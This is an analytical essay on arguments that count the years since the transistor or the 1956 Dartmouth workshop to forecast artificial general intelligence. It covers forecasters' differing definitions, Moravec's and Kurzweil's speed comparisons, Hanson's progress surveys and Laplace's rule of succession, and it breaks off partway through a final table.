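# From the first transistor to general AI: what the elapsed time says about how fast the field can move

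## Which seventy years: the start dates, the end dates and the interval between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive, and they use many kinds of evidence, including trends in what existing systems can do, the growth of computing power, and surveys of researchers. An elapsed-time argument rests on much less evidence. Someone picks an event near the beginning of computing or AI research, counts the years since, and draws a conclusion about how soon AGI will come.

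People often cite "about seventy years" in support of opposite conclusions about how soon general AI will arrive. Some note that the time from the first transistor to machines that write software and prove theorems fits inside one long human life, and infer that the rest can't take much longer. Others note that researchers have been working on general AI since the 1950s and still haven't achieved it, and infer that we shouldn't expect it soon. The figure depends on the start and end dates, which people who quote it often leave unstated.

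Published versions start from different machines. The World Economic Forum's *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments* (2024) starts with the digital computers of the 1940s and describes AI as having come "a long way in a relatively short space of time". An expert's account in the World Economic Forum's *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?* (2022) covers ninety years, from the robotic mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950 to find its way out of a labyrinth to the likely arrival by 2040 of *transformative* AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The version that runs from the transistor to AGI seems to have no established originator and is best taken as an informal framing.

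### The transistor and the machines before it

A transistor is a small piece of semiconductor in which a voltage controls a current, so it can amplify a signal or work as a switch. A digital computer is built from a great many switches. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain demonstrated the first working transistor at Bell Telephone Laboratories on 23 December 1947 and shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics with their colleague William Shockley.

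Electronic computers are older than the transistor. Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of the Second World War, was fast, but engineers had to rewire it by hand for each new task, according to Science News's history of computing. The US Army unveiled ENIAC, the first all-electronic general-purpose digital computer, in February 1946. It had more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, weighed 30 tons and did about 5,000 additions a second. The logic of the modern computer also came before the transistor. In his 1945 design for ENIAC's successor, John von Neumann described a machine that keeps its program in memory alongside its data, which is how nearly every computer still works.

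The transistor's small size made it important to computing. Computers can be built from vacuum tubes, but tubes take up room, run hot and use a lot of power, which RedShark News gives as the reason such machines did not scale. According to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*, engineers in Europe and the United States had looked for a semiconductor replacement through much of the first half of the twentieth century. Once they had the transistor, they began putting several on a single chip (from 1959), and Intel announced its first microprocessor in 1971. Later growth in computing power built on these steps. Anyone who thinks AI was held back mainly by a lack of computing power therefore has a decent reason to start in 1947, the year of the first transistor.

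### Other places to start the clock

Somebody who thinks the ideas mattered more will want an earlier date. In 1936 Alan Turing published "On Computable Numbers", which introduced the universal machine, a single device that can carry out any computation given the right instructions. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first mathematical model of a neural network. *The AI Timeline*, an online chronology, lists the 1943 paper under AI theory, and Turing's machine, ENIAC and the transistor under computing. The sorting is rough, but it marks a real difference, since the transistor's date belongs to the history of the equipment.

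Turing's other candidate paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", came out in 1950. In it he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the summer of 1956, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Shannon held a workshop at Dartmouth College. Their funding proposal had named the field "artificial intelligence", and most histories of AI as an organised field begin with that workshop.

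The latest serious candidate for a start date is 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a deep neural network (a network with many layers, which learns from examples). Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) observe in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* that people usually describe the seventy years since Dartmouth as a long preamble followed by a revolution from about that year. They doubt this account, and suspect that the interesting question is whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or a change in budget, and that benchmark curves won't settle it. The answer affects which years to count. The first 56 years since Dartmouth belong to the same effort as current work if 2012 brought mostly money and hardware, but they may have little to do with the approach now in use if it brought a change in kind.

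Which date is right depends on the claim. A person who says "they've been trying for all these years and failed" has to start when people began trying, and Bardeen and Brattain were trying to replace the vacuum tube. 1947 is simply the wrong year for that argument. 1956 is about right, or 1950 if one is generous. A person who says "look how far we've come" has more freedom, because nobody need have been aiming at AGI at the outset. (But then why stop at 1947? The same speaker could begin with Turing in 1936 or, with some nerve, with Charles Babbage's designs of the 1830s.)

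Seventy years is the time from the Dartmouth workshop in the summer of 1956 to the summer of 2026. The transistor is too old to fit that figure, since it turned 70 in December 2017 and turns 79 in December 2026.

### What counts as arrival

The other end of the interval is harder to fix, because forecasters set different bars.

In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, earlier than his median because he puts a good deal of probability on much later dates. His forecast is conditional on no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research.

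The 2034 median assumes no pause, but Alexander also gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes impossible for humans to stop. Some of those pauses would presumably come before AGI, so a median that allowed for them would be later than 2034.

The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a good deal more demanding. The institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI, for this panel, means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

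- it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in *every*, mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation;
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The panelists then estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this if it does happen. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. If it does happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, and expected it in 2047 if it does happen.

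The panel's 50% year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, an outcome the panel gives an 80% chance. The unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. It reaches one half when the conditional probability is 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. That is midway between the panel's 50% and 75% years, and linear interpolation gives 2057 or 2058. This conversion is rough because it treats a set of medians as one person's estimates. Without the condition, the experts' interval from the transistor is closer to 110 years than 103.

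Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has a question on the "first general AI system" with about 1,900 forecasters. On 26 October 2026 their median was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The criteria appear in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market on Manifold that copies the question. Among other things, a single system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the judges can send it text, images and audio files. It must also have robotic skills, which neither Alexander nor the institute requires. Manifold traders have put the expected year at 2036. Part of the gap may arise because the expected year is a mean, which a few very late guesses pull well past the median.

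The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, sets the highest bar for AGI but gives the earliest dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such AI arrives before 2028. They also forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI.

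The main cause of the revision was a new estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Zvi Mowshowitz takes that estimate seriously but doesn't go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

These forecasts also aren't independent. Alexander said in June that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project and sided with Eli Lifland's later dates over those of Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher was then around 2030, but he has since moved it to 2027, so Alexander's 2034 may well be out of date by his own standard.

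Definitions seem to explain only part of the spread in forecasts, since a stricter one adds just a few years when the same person or crowd makes both forecasts. On Metaculus, the median for a "weakly general" system is September 2027, a little over three years before the median for a general system. Alexander thinks it about as likely as not that less than four years will separate AGI from AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. But the AI Futures Project, whose definition is at least as strict as the institute's, forecasts a date more than twenty years earlier than the institute does. The institute's cost limit, and its requirement that most of a panel agree, might explain some of that gap. The rest probably comes from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

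The end date also depends on whether it marks when AI *could* do the work or when it *does*. Alexander gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. Anyone who defines the arrival of AGI by the second date could add most of a decade to every interval here.

### The claim that it has already arrived

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, would put the end date at about now. At the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, he imagined people asking in a couple of years when AGI was created. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes his answer, "I think it's going to be about this time," and reports that he thought it might be about this model. This is also a forecast of a kind, since it predicts where later opinion will place the date.

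Part of the case for calling Astra AGI was its score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system picks up new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which organises the test, points out that the puzzles, unlike the world, are closed and deterministic, and that a perfect score does not prove AGI. Astra also scored only 62.7% when the foundation ran it with the neutral software it uses to compare models from different companies. None of this strictly refutes Brockman's remark, since he did not tie it to a testable definition.

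The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, has the same problem more severely. It ends its list of nine predictions for the coming twelve months with the words "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every autumn, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), asks what he could grade this one against, since he has not defined AGI.

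### The intervals side by side

The table gives the number of whole calendar years from each of six start dates to the end of 2026 and to four forecast dates. The forecasts keep the definitions and conditions described above. Lifland and colleagues give very roughly even odds of arrival by the end of their forecast year. The Forecasting Research Institute's year is the experts' median, conditional on arrival before 2100.

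| Start date | Elapsed by December 2026 | To 2027, Lifland and colleagues | To 2030, Metaculus | To 2034, Astral Codex Ten | To 2050, Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's universal machine, 1936 | 90 | 91 | 94 | 98 | 114 |
| ENIAC, 1946 | 80 | 81 | 84 | 88 | 104 |
| Transistor, 1947 | 79 | 80 | 83 | 87 | 103 |
| Turing's imitation game, 1950 | 76 | 77 | 80 | 84 | 100 |
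| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 71 | 74 | 78 | 94 |
| Deep learning, 2012 | 14 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 38 |

Seventy turns up once, for Dartmouth to the present. From the transistor to AGI the forecasts give anything from 80 to 103 years.

Moving the start from Turing's universal machine to Dartmouth shortens an interval by 20 years, nearly as much as the 23 years between the earliest and latest forecasts. An early start also makes the disagreement between forecasts look small. The longest forecast interval is about 1.25 times the shortest when counted from 1936, but about two and a half times the shortest when counted from 2012. The gap is 23 years in both cases, but someone who counts from the 1930s or 1940s can easily conclude that the forecasters more or less agree.

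### Completed and unfinished intervals

The 79 years from the transistor to today and the 87 years from the transistor to Alexander's median are different kinds of quantity, though people call both "the interval". The 87 years is a completed interval whose end date, 2034, is an assumption. The 79 years is an unfinished interval, in which AGI, on some definition, has not yet arrived.

The completed interval from the first transistor to AGI, *T*, is the time elapsed so far, *t*, plus the remaining wait, *R*. We know *t*, and forecasters are trying to estimate *R*. Nobody can state *T* without already having a value for *R*, so a completed interval can't serve as independent evidence about the date of AGI. A person who argues that AGI must be close because it will have taken only 87 years from the transistor is already assuming a date for AGI.

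Statisticians call an interval right-censored if it has not ended when observation stops. If a patient is still alive at the end of a five-year medical trial, the doctors record a survival time of more than five years, rather than exactly five. The interval *T* from the first transistor to general AI is also unfinished, so we know only that *T* > 79 years.

The completed and unfinished intervals can move in opposite directions. On 20 June 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was February 2033, which puts the completed interval at about 85 years from the transistor in 1947. By 26 October, the median was November 2030, or about 83 years. The completed interval had shrunk by more than two years because forecasters had revised *R*, while the unfinished one had grown by four months.

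Whether the interval is finished depends on the definition of general AI. It ended after 79 years if one agrees with Brockman, but under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition it is still running, with perhaps decades to go. For the "weakly general" system on Metaculus, the lower end of the October range was 23 September 2026, a date already past, so the crowd evidently gave some probability to the milestone having been met.

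The pessimist's version of the seventy-years argument can legitimately use the unfinished interval, because it is a fact that AGI has not arrived yet, and one can ask what that implies. The optimist's version, that seventy or eighty years is a short time to get from the first transistor to AGI, also requires AGI to be nearly here, and we can't infer that from the number of years so far.

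## What an average speed over seventy years can and cannot show

The optimist's argument is easier to test with its steps written out:

1. Machines went from single switches to nearly human performance within one lifetime.
2. That is very fast beside evolution, or beside earlier technology.
3. Past speed is a guide to future speed.
4. So the remaining steps will be quick.

People seldom state all four. They tend to offer the second, as a striking comparison, and let the audience fill in the rest.

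### Computers against nervous systems

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made such a comparison in September 1964, in the sixth episode of the BBC series *Horizon* (Dangerous Minds, *Predictions about the year 2000 by Arthur C. Clarke from 1964*). TechRadar's *We should regard it as a privilege to be stepping stones* (2026) quotes him calling the computers of the day "complete morons" and predicting that they would start to think in "another generation", which means by about 1994 if a generation is 25 or 30 years. He expected mechanical evolution to be "thousands of times swifter" than organic evolution, but he doesn't explain in these remarks how he arrived at that figure.

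In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), the roboticist Hans Moravec matched the largest nervous systems of successive geological periods with the memory of big computers in successive decades, counting one neuron as one bit (a binary digit).

| Animals | Neurons | Million years ago | Computers with about as many bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Cambrian worms | a few hundred | 570 | 1940 |
| First vertebrates | 100,000 | 470 | 1955 |
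| First amphibians | a few million | 370 | 1965 |
| Small mammals | several hundred million | 220 | 1985 |
| Early primates | several billion | just under 65 | 1995 |
| Hominid apes | 20 billion | 30 | 2000 |
| Humans | 100 billion | present | 2005 (his forecast) |

Evolution took 570 million years to go from a few hundred to 100 billion, and engineers took 65 years, which makes the engineers nearly nine million times faster. Moravec rounds this to ten million. The increase amounts to about 28 doublings, each of which took evolution some 20 million years and the computer industry a little over two years. The ratio is fairly steady, staying between roughly 6 million and 16 million from one row to the next.

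Moravec's comparison treats the speed as more or less constant, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks it rises. He argued in *Kurzweil's Law* (2004) that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, produces more capable methods that go into making the next stage, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he complains that few people have really absorbed this.

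Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, retold the idea as a story in *The AI Revolution* (2015). A man from 1750 is brought to 2015, where the shock might kill him. To shock someone else as badly, he would have to bring a person to 1750 from about 12,000 BC, before farming, because someone from 1500 would only be surprised. A hunter-gatherer who wanted to do the same would need to go back more than 100,000 years further. So the amount of progress that might kill someone with shock took over 100,000 years at first, then about 12,000, and most recently a couple of hundred.

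Kurzweil's law replaces the third step with a stronger claim. If he is right, the past average speed is a bad guide to the future because it is too low.

### Hanson's version

The economist Robin Hanson used an argument of the same form to reach the opposite conclusion. Starting in 2012, he asked AI researchers he met how far their subfield had come in the previous 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. He then extrapolated at the same rate, so a subfield that had covered 5% of the distance in 20 years would need another 380 years, and one that had covered 10% would need another 180.

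Hanson's own guess for the parts of AI he knew best was 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. He concluded that at current rates there was "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries". AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, reproduces the passage in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI). His percentages imply about two to four centuries, and they would have to be closer to 1% to imply "a great many".

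AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the expert answers Hanson collected up to 2017, of which 15 are usable. Nine are between 5% and 10%. Three are lower, including one of less than 1% for robotic grasping. The other three are higher. One is 20% for natural language processing, and two put constraint satisfaction (finding values that fit a set of rules, as in timetabling) already past human level. The median is 5%, so Hanson summarised his sample fairly.

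AI Impacts extrapolated from the same sample and got a median of 372 years from 2020. A single answer in 2012 that the field had come 5% of the way in 20 years gives exactly this number, because the whole distance would take 400 years and 28 of them had passed by 2020. The median looks far more precise than it is. Counting from 2012, an answer of 1% leaves 1,980 years and an answer of 20% leaves 80, and researchers answering after a minute's thought at a party could easily differ by that much.

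A larger survey gave much shorter times. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question, about what share of the way their subfield had come since they started working in it, and used 107 of the answers. Extrapolating from those answers in the same way gives a median of 36 years from 2020, or 2056. However, the answers from the eight respondents with at least 20 years in their subfield give 142 years, and those from respondents with less than 10 years give 24.

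AI Impacts offers two explanations for this gap. Newcomers may overrate recent progress, or most of the progress may really be recent, so that averaging over a long career gives a low speed. A hypothetical example shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose a subfield's performance doubles every five years and will reach human level ten years from now. If today's level is 1, human level is 4.

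- A researcher who started twenty years ago began at 1/16. She has seen a rise of 15/16 in 20 years, has 3 units to go, and extrapolates to 64 more years.
- A researcher who started five years ago began at 1/2. He has seen a rise of 1/2 in 5 years, also has 3 units to go, and extrapolates to 30.

Both are judging the same subfield, and the right answer is 10. Linear extrapolation predicts progress that is too slow in both cases, but the veteran's error is larger, and Hanson asked only veterans. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought progress in their subfield was accelerating. So did four of the nine people in Hanson's sample whose views on this are recorded, three of whom joined his list in 2015 or later.

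The long estimates for language have held up poorly. The 20% answer for natural language processing dates from 2013 and implies human level in about 2093. A 10% answer for language from 2016 implies 2196. In June 2026 Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that AI was in a certain sense already "smart" enough for most knowledge work, and that its remaining faults were confusion, hallucination, a lack of initiative and a poor grasp of its own situation. Those faults are serious, but a language researcher today would be unlikely to put the field only a tenth or a fifth of the way to human level. The answers on robotic grasping may have held up better.

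Other arguments from slow progress look back less than twenty years. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) puts the probability of AGI within ten years at no more than 1–2%, on the grounds that there had been no ground-breaking result since AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go in March 2016 and that the current rate was too slow. The post considers separately whether progress will speed up, and gives reasons for doubt: excitement about AI was already high, talented researchers might be the bottleneck, and some people expected another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, which did not come. One reader immediately objected that AI performance and hardware had changed pace around 2012. Another predicted that within a decade machines would do high-school mathematics and write news stories that readers couldn't tell from a journalist's. The ten years run until late 2028, so AGI may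 still not arrive within them, but 1–2% now looks much too low.

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* uses an even shorter window. It describes a moderate improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, and another from GPT-4 to the later o3-mini, and calls this progress slow and incremental. A short window avoids the problem of the veteran's average, but it makes the forecast depend on whichever models fall inside it, and these models are now old.

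### A speed needs a distance

The optimist and the pessimist are using the same formula. Let *t* be the time since the start date and *f* the fraction of the distance covered so far. At constant speed, the remaining wait is

*R* = *t* × (1 − *f*) / *f*.

The transistor is *t* = 79 years old. At the same average speed, the remaining wait is 4 years if the fraction of the work already done, *f*, is 95%, 79 years if it is 50%, and 711 years if it is 10%. The elapsed time only sets the scale of these estimates. Nearly all of the disagreement is about *f*, which we cannot infer from the elapsed time.

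There is no agreed way to measure what percentage of the way to AGI we have come. Open Philanthropy (2021), a grant-making foundation, published a report on how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI. The foundation deliberately left the percentage question out of the report because it considered the question difficult and driven by judgment.

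In Moravec's work, the gap between computers and humans depends heavily on the choice of measure. When he compares computers with evolution by memory, the best personal computers of 2000 had reached the level of apes, one step short of humans. Elsewhere in the same article he measures brains by processing speed, in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He estimates that a computer needs about 1,000 MIPS to do the work of the human retina, and scales this up by weight of tissue to about 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. By this measure, a good computer of 2000, at 1,000 MIPS, was the equal of a guppy and 100,000 times too slow to match a human.

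Moravec notes that the alignment of bits to neurons is arbitrary and that shifting it doesn't affect the slope. That's correct, but the alignment determines when the two lines meet. If one neuron is worth a thousand bits, reaching the human level takes ten more doublings, or about 23 more years at the rate in his table. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 130 billion bits, more than his figure for a person, but we can infer very little from that about whether it can do a person's job.

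Moravec's estimate of the distance also changed. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, he put the gap between computers and brains at a factor of one million and thought engineers could close it in ten years. In 2000 he compared brains with the personal computers of the previous year and again found a gap of one million. This was partly because he was now looking at cheaper machines, but he had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power. Research computers around 1980 ran at about 1 MIPS, so his earlier estimate implies a brain equivalent to about a million MIPS, a hundredth of his later one. Anyone who divided the distance by the speed in 1978 would have badly underestimated the distance, even with a roughly correct speed.

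Kurzweil's law has the same problem, made worse because he measures progress in general. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2005), a summary of a talk, bases his large totals on the rule that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. The next ten decades then bring 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at today's rate, which is evidently the source of his claim that the century will see 20,000 years of progress. The summary also gives a figure of 10,000 years' worth of change in 90 years, which is close to the nine-decade sum of 10,220. But it equates this with the change of the *last* 10,000 years, which is not the same as 10,000 years of progress at today's rate.

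Under Kurzweil's rule, the rate of progress doubles every decade. Measured in years of progress at the 2005 rate, the decade before 2005 equals 10 years, the one before that 5, the one before that 2.5, and all of history about 20. The next decade, at double the rate, also equals 20, so humanity should have made as much progress between 2005 and 2015 as in its whole existence before then. That may be true of the number of transistors in the world, but it plainly isn't true of medicine or moral philosophy.

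*How Much Progress?*, a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), raises the same difficulty. It says it is unclear what Kurzweil means by "progress", suggests that it may have something to do with human knowledge, understanding or well-being, and concludes that, if so, he "must be wildly wrong". Urban at least defines a unit, how shocked an imaginary visitor would be, but he decides the level of shock himself.

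An argument from past speed can work when it includes an estimate of how far there is left to go. Alexander makes such an argument about the gap between AGI and AI that outdoes the top human geniuses. He says that in many fields AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and that the gap between experts and geniuses is smaller, so crossing it should take less time. He cites chess and Go, where machines went from beating some professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. Because he states the premise that the second gap is smaller, readers can dispute it. Astral Codex Ten gives a reason to do so, which is that AI learns from examples, and there are fewer of them at the top of the human range.

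### Thirty years at one MIPS

Even if the distance is agreed, the average speed over a long period may not match the speed in any part of it. AI research is the clearest case. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, calls the years from 1960 to 1990 "the long stall". Computing power per dollar rose throughout, doubling every two years until the end of the 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s. AI researchers got almost none of the benefit, because their budgets fell as fast as the prices. They used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Each ran at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec rates as barely the brainpower of an insect.

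After 1990 the price of a research machine stopped falling and its power began to double every year, reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000. The power available to an AI program therefore grew a thousandfold over the forty years to 2000, which is ten doublings, or one every four years on average. But it never doubled at that rate, because it was flat for the first thirty years and then doubled every year for the last ten.

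Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take 100 million MIPS, which is 100,000 times the figure for 2000. That is between 16 and 17 doublings, which would take until about 2066 at the forty-year average rate and until about 2017 at the rate of the 1990s. A forecaster in 1990 who averaged over the previous thirty years would have found no growth and concluded that the hardware would never arrive. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that it would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s, which is much closer to the date implied by the 1990s rate than to the date implied by the average.

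The recent rate is not always the right one to use. In 1965 it would have been far too high. Moravec trusted the rate of the 1990s because AI budgets couldn't shrink any further once researchers were already working on personal computers. That reason was about causes, and he could not have found it by averaging over a longer or shorter period.

Extrapolating the acceleration itself, as Kurzweil does, is also risky. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess takes literally the idea that progress at the pace of the year 2000 doubles in fourteen years, then again in seven, and so on, and finds that it soon becomes absurd. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into 28 years, and progress becomes infinite in 2028. A rate that doubles every ten years never becomes infinite, but it can't keep doubling forever either, and we can't tell from Kurzweil's law when it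 will stop.

People who work with AI revise their sense of its speed much faster than any long average could. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought in October 2025 that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would need another decade to work. Two months later he had tried some new ones and wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." In those two months the time since the Dartmouth workshop grew by a quarter of one percent. (One man's change of mind is weak evidence about AI, and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, asks whether 2026 may turn out to be one more cycle of hype.)

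### Where the arrival date gets in

The phrase "nearly human performance" in the first step of the optimist's argument can mean two things. If it means that AGI is only a few years away, the argument assumes its conclusion. If it means that today's machines can do most of what people can do, it is a claim about the fraction *f* and needs support from tests and measurements of the machines.

The circular reasoning is hard to see in the comparison with evolution, because engineers come out far faster whenever AGI arrives. Evolution took 570 million years to get from the first Cambrian nervous systems to humans. If AGI arrives in 2032, 85 years after the transistor, engineers will have been 6.7 million times faster. If it arrives in 2050, they will have been 5.5 million times faster, and even if it takes until 2500, about a million times faster. The comparison therefore gives no reason to expect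 an early date.

The disagreement between forecasts is easier to see in the years remaining than in the total counted from 1947. Two such forecasts are 2032, midway between the Metaculus and Astral Codex Ten medians, and 2050, the expert median from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| AGI arrives | Interval from the transistor | Wait from 2026 | Fraction covered by 2026, at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
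| 2032 | 85 years | 6 years | 93% |
| 2050 | 103 years | 24 years | 77% |

Whether general AI arrives in 2032 or 2050, the total time since the first transistor would be about one long life, but the wait from 2026 would be six years in the first case and 24 in the second. A student who starts university in 2026 would have only just settled into a first job by 2032 and would be in mid-career by 2050.

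Suppose a historian established that the interval from the transistor to AGI is 94 years, give or take 9. An error of about 10% would be remarkably small for a forecast of this kind. But subtracting the 79 years that have already passed doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so the remaining wait is 15 years, give or take 9, an error of 60%.

### What a lifetime does rule out

The elapsed time supports a weaker version of the speed argument. Machines acquired some human skills within decades of 1947, not the many centuries that somebody might have predicted then on the ground that nature needed hundreds of millions of years. The intervals for these skills are complete, so they don't depend on an assumed end date. In chess, for example, the chart in Moravec's book shows programs rising from a rating of 800 in 1956, about the level of a small child, to over 2,700 and the world championship in 1997,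 41 years later. Conversation in ordinary language took longer, but still less than a human lifetime.

This counts against Hanson's longer estimates. If one large subfield has gone from a tenth or a fifth of the way to human level to somewhere near it in little more than a decade, the method that predicted it would need another 80 to 180 years has failed a fair test, and its results for the other subfields deserve less trust. This progress also refutes the idea that engineers must move at anything like evolution's pace. *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, from MIRI, a research institute best known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, contrasts the geologic timescale of evolution with the months and years of technology. It concludes only that such considerations make very early dates harder to rule out.

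The average speed since 1947 doesn't rule out a wait of centuries for AGI, because the skills that machines still lack may be the hard ones. Astral Codex Ten lists several ways this could happen. AI may need a kind of continuous learning and memory that present workarounds can't supply, or the shortage of computing power that Alexander expects around 2028 may slow progress more than he thinks. AGI could also come sooner if AI begins to speed up AI research. Alexander has no settled view on how strong that effect will be, and he doesn't try to estimate it from the years since 1947. He bases his median of 2034 mainly on how quickly the length of task that AI can complete has grown in the last few years.

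## What decades without success say about the remaining wait

One can argue for pessimism without estimating how far AI has come. Researchers set out to build general AI in 1956, seventy years have passed without it (unless one agrees with Brockman), and a long run of failures is a reason to expect more of them. Somebody who has turned the key of an old car seventy times without starting it doesn't expect much from the next turn. In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to calculate the chance that the next try succeeds, given one assumption about what a person believed before the first try.

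### Laplace's rule for a run of failures

Seventy years of failure can't establish that AGI can never arrive. The obvious estimate of the yearly chance of success would imply this, because it divides the number of successes by the number of attempts, which gives 0/70.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes Laplace's alternative, which uses an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. For AI, each year is one draw, or *trial*. A white ball means that AGI arrives that year, a black ball means that it doesn't, and *p* is the unknown share of white balls, which stays the same from year to year. Laplace assumed that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely before anyone draws. This is called a uniform prior, where a *prior* is the probability given to something before taking the evidence into account.

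For a given *p*, the probability of *N* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Averaged over all values of *p*, it is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*N* d*p* = 1/(*N* + 1).

In the same way, the probability of *N* + *n* failures in a row is 1/(*N* + *n* + 1). Dividing this by 1/(*N* + 1) gives the probability that the next *n* years all fail, given that the last *N* have:

(*N* + 1)/(*N* + *n* + 1).

The chance of at least one success within the next *n* years is whatever remains, so it is

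*n*/(*N* + *n* + 1).

With *n* = 1, this probability is 1/(*N* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession when there have been no successes. (The rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two.) With *n* = *N* + 1, the probability is one half, so the median wait is always about as long as the wait so far.

The failures make high values of *p* less believable, but they don't change *p* itself. Before the first trial, there is a 95% probability that *p* is more than 5% a year. After 70 failures, that probability is 2.6%, and *p* is about as likely as not to be less than 1% a year.

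### The calculation from the calendar

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris applied the rule to AGI in a January 2020 talk to a Stanford student club, transcribed as *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. He treated each year that people try to build an AGI as one draw of a ball, so after 60 years without success, the chance for the next year is 1 in 62. He put the chance within 50 years at around 40%, though the formula gives 50/111, or 45%. He counted from 1960, which he believed was the year of the first AI conference. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop instead gives 44%. He didn't claim much for the argument. His own estimate for the same 50 years was about 70% that day, partly because many more clever people were going into AI, and he mentioned that counting researcher-years instead of calendar years gives a much shorter wait.

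In the 2021 Open Philanthropy study *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson did the same calculation for the years 1957 to 2020. Those 64 years without success gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. With six more years without success, *N* is 70 at the end of 2026, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/81, or 12.3%.

Between 2020 and 2026, the estimate for 2036 fell from 20% to 12%, even though AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to writing software in those years. This is a limitation of the method. Its only new input each year is whether AGI arrived, so a year of great progress lowers the estimate as much as a year with none. Davidson meant his figures only as a starting point, which a forecaster could then adjust for progress.

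### Why the start date matters so much

The ten-year chance depends heavily on the start date.

| Counting from | Failed years by the end of 2026 | Chance of AGI in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Even odds by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor, 1947 | 79 | 1.2% | 11.1% | 2106 |
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 2097 |
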